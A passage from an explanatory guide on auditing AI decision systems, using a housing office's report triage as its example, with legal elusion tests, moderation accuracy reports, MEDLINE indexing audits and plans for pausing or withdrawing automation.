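cases, where r is the new error rate, τ is the tolerance, b is the share of cases audited in normal times, and a larger A means rarer false alarms. The first term is the time needed to gather enough evidence, even if the organisation checks every case once it suspects trouble. The second is the wait for the next audited case. An office that audits 6% of reports waits for only about 18 reports, but one that audits one in 1,000 could wait for 1,000.

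A visible change in the inputs can prompt extra audits during that wait. In Cao's experiments, however, harmless changes triggered requests for nearly every label under the rule. The housing office could double its audits during a cold spell, but it should set a maximum number of audits in advance.

### Elusion tests in legal document review

Lawyers have a similar problem when software searches a company's files for documents relevant to a lawsuit, because nobody reads the ones it rejects. In an elusion test, reviewers read a random sample of the rejected documents. The share of the sample that is relevant is the elusion rate. Multiplying it by the number of rejected documents estimates how many relevant documents the software missed.

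The patent case *Deal Genius v. O2COOL*, which involved a keyword search rather than an AI, shows how such a test can mislead. Deal Genius handed over 54 documents, then sampled 2,397 of the roughly 590,000 it had rejected and found two relevant ones. In his 2023 ruling, *Order Addressing the Parties' Dispute re Elusion Testing and Additional Search Terms*, the court's special master, Favro, calculated an elusion rate (the share of rejected documents that are relevant) of 0.08%. By then the rejected set had grown to 662,502 documents, so he estimated that it contained about 530 relevant ones, nearly ten times the number handed over. Because the sample contained only two relevant documents, the true number could plausibly be anywhere from about 70 to 2,000.

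At O2COOL's request, Deal Genius ran one more search of the rejected documents. It found 28 documents, all relevant and none of them in the sample. Favro thought this cast doubt on the test, partly because the rejected set contained so many irrelevant emails. But a properly drawn random sample of that size would miss all 28 about 89% of the time, while a targeted search could easily find such a rare cluster. Favro ordered Deal Genius to review 50 more documents that another search had found.

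For the housing office, the reports that the AI marks routine are the equivalent of the rejected documents. In the earlier full-handover example, the cautious AI marked 364 of 400 reports routine, and two of those were urgent. Although its elusion rate was only about 0.5%, it missed two of the 20 urgent reports, or 10%, which would mean 100 missed emergencies a month. *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution*, published by the legal technology association ACEDS, recommends also sampling the documents that reviewers have already classified, because an elusion sample alone can overestimate the share of relevant documents found.

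The same test works on AI decisions. *LLM-Based Test Oracles* (2026) used a language model to exclude 2,067 papers from a literature review. Two of the researchers then read a random 207 of these without seeing the model's labels or each other's. They found one wrong exclusion, or 0.48%, with a 95% interval from 0.01% to 2.66%. At the top of that range, the model would have wrongly excluded about 55 papers, compared with the 115 that the researchers kept.

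Courts don't always require such figures. In *Schulte v. LinkedIn*, a generative AI tool made the final decisions about relevance and people checked samples from each category, according to DLA Piper (2026). Arnold & Porter's *Court Declines to Give Generative AI Review Special Scrutiny* (2026) reports that the judge refused to order the elusion estimates the plaintiffs asked for. Paul Hastings' *When the AI Is the Reviewer* contrasts this with a 2 July 2026 order from a court in the same district, which required a company to hand over a random sample of training documents that its reviewers had marked as not relevant.

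### What organisations publish

EU law requires large online platforms to report regularly on the accuracy and error rate of their automated moderation, according to the European Commission. TikTok's *Digital Services Act* (2025), a summary of one such report, gives an accuracy of 99.2% for the first half of 2025, compared with 99.12% for the previous six months. According to Social Media Today, TikTok reported that in the second half of 2025 automated systems dealt with 93.8% of violating content without human review, and that 97.6% of automated enforcement decisions were "confirmed as correct".

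These numbers are hard to use because TikTok doesn't explain in its summary who judged accuracy or how they chose the cases. The 97.6% may also measure something different from the 99.2%, so the two figures don't establish a decline. A figure for enforcement decisions also excludes harmful videos that the system wrongly left up. If the housing office audited only the reports that the AI marked urgent, it would likewise miss urgent reports that the AI hadn't marked.

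An outside audit can be more informative. MEDLINE, the main database of medical research, has used an algorithm to assign subject terms to all new articles since 2022. The National Library of Medicine says people also review about a third of them, but it chooses these by type, such as clinical trials, so they don't represent the rest. Amar-Zifkin, Ekmekjian and colleagues (2025), in *Algorithmic indexing in MEDLINE frequently overlooks important concepts*, drew a random sample of articles that no person had reviewed. Two librarians independently listed each article's main concepts before seeing the algorithm's terms. Of the 711 articles assessed, 47% had inadequate terms, and 43% had no term for an important concept. The study didn't test human indexers in the same way, so it doesn't show how much better they would have done.

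### Checking the auditors

Auditors can also get worse, since people who rarely practise a judgement probably lose skill at it, and this can look like a decline in the AI. Suppose the AI departs from the office's usual standard on 1% of automated reports, and auditors make mistakes on 2%, independently of the AI. They then disagree on about 3%. If lack of practice raises the auditors' mistakes to 5%, disagreement rises to about 6%, and the alarm at 11 will probably sound within two weeks even though the AI is as good as before.

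Auditors may also adopt the AI's habits, which is more dangerous. They don't see its answers during the audit, but they see its markings in case files every day, and new recruits may never learn another standard. If the AI departed from last year's standard on 6% of reports and the auditors had come to share half of those departures, the audit would find disagreement on only 3%.

The office can test for both problems by keeping a few hundred reports on which experienced staff agreed before the handover, and slipping some into the auditors' work each month. If auditors match the old answers less often and the office hasn't changed the rules, they are applying a different standard or taking less care. The office should also have a second auditor mark some of the current reports. The Bureau of Labor Statistics found that two experts coding the same descriptions agreed about 70% of the time.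 If auditors agree with each other only that often, one auditor's disagreement with the AI would be weak evidence of an AI error.

Rare disagreements are also easy to overlook. An auditor who expects nearly every report to be routine may skim and miss the same urgent detail that the AI missed. With partial automation, the office can mix the 200 audited reports, unlabeled, into the thousand or so that staff still mark each week. Staff then stay in practice and give the audited reports the same attention as the rest. After a full handover, staff no longer mark other reports, so the office could add reports known to be urgent to the audit and count how many the auditors catch.

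### Pausing, narrowing and withdrawing

The office should write down its responses before the handover, when nobody has a bad result to explain away. For example:

| Finding | Response |
|---|---|
| At least 11 disagreements in the weekly 200 | Audit another 200 automated reports that week |
| At least 11 in the second 200 too | Pause automation while a senior officer reads the disputed reports |
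| Most disputes concern one kind of report | Return that kind to staff and automate the rest |
| The disputes have no clear common cause | Withdraw automation until the AI passes a new comparison |
| The auditors caused the disagreements | Retrain them and repeat the audit |

The second sample cuts the chance of a false pause from 4% a week to 0.16%, or about 8% a year. If agreement has fallen to 94%, the office still pauses after 2.3 weeks on average. Waiting for confirmation is reasonable when the extra disagreements cost little, since at 94% each automated report still saves $0.40 on average. But one confirmed case of a missed gas leak should be enough to send all reports about gas back to staff immediately.

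The Bureau of Labor Statistics narrowed its automation in this way during the pandemic. For 2020, people coded every case that mentioned "covid" or "corona", according to the Bureau's *Automated Coding of Injury and Illness Data*. The software's share of occupation codes fell from 90% to 65%, according to the Bureau's *Percent of SOII codes automatically assigned by survey year*. After the Bureau added these cases to the training data, the software assigned about 92% of all codes for 2021–22. That figure fell to 81% for 2023, when the Bureau adopted a new coding system and could not convert all its old examples cleanly. These automation rates don't show how often people would have agreed with the software's codes.

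If errors have risen across many kinds of report, the office can try a higher confidence threshold. *On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift* (2025) describes a method that monitors many thresholds at once and drops each one when the evidence shows that it breaks the error limit. If none remains, the model needs a more substantial update. The limit on false alarms applies to each threshold separately, not to all together. A threshold may also remain only because there is not yet enough evidence against it, so the office should test the new threshold on fresh audits before relying on it.

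An office can withdraw the AI only if people are available to do the work. At five minutes each, 15,500 reports a month take about 1,300 hours, which is the work of roughly eight full-time staff. The office should arrange this cover before the handover. If it has let those staff go and has no replacements, it may feel forced to keep an AI that has failed its audits.

### Measuring again after a change of model

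A new AI version needs its own evidence, but the audits make this easier to gather. After six months, the office has about 5,200 blind decisions on automated reports, and staff decisions on every report below the threshold. If staff made those decisions blind too, the office can run the new version on all of these reports, giving each audited report a weight of about 18 to reflect its chance of selection. It can then choose a new threshold and confirm it on fresh reports.

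When the National Library of Medicine replaced MEDLINE's algorithm in 2024, it similarly compared both versions on a random sample of about 40,000 articles from 2017 to 2022. The F1 score for basic labels such as age group and sex rose from 62% to 87%. A comparison on old articles can't show how the new version handles new topics, so audits are still necessary after the switch.

Some AI systems change continuously, so there is no single version to test. *Monitoring Risks in Test-Time Adaptation* (2025) extends the method of Podkopaev and Ramdas to such systems by scoring each decision with the version that made it. The result is again an average, so it could hide a bad recent update. The housing office would do better to accept updates only on fixed dates, repeat the comparison each time, and audit perhaps 400 reports a week for the first month.
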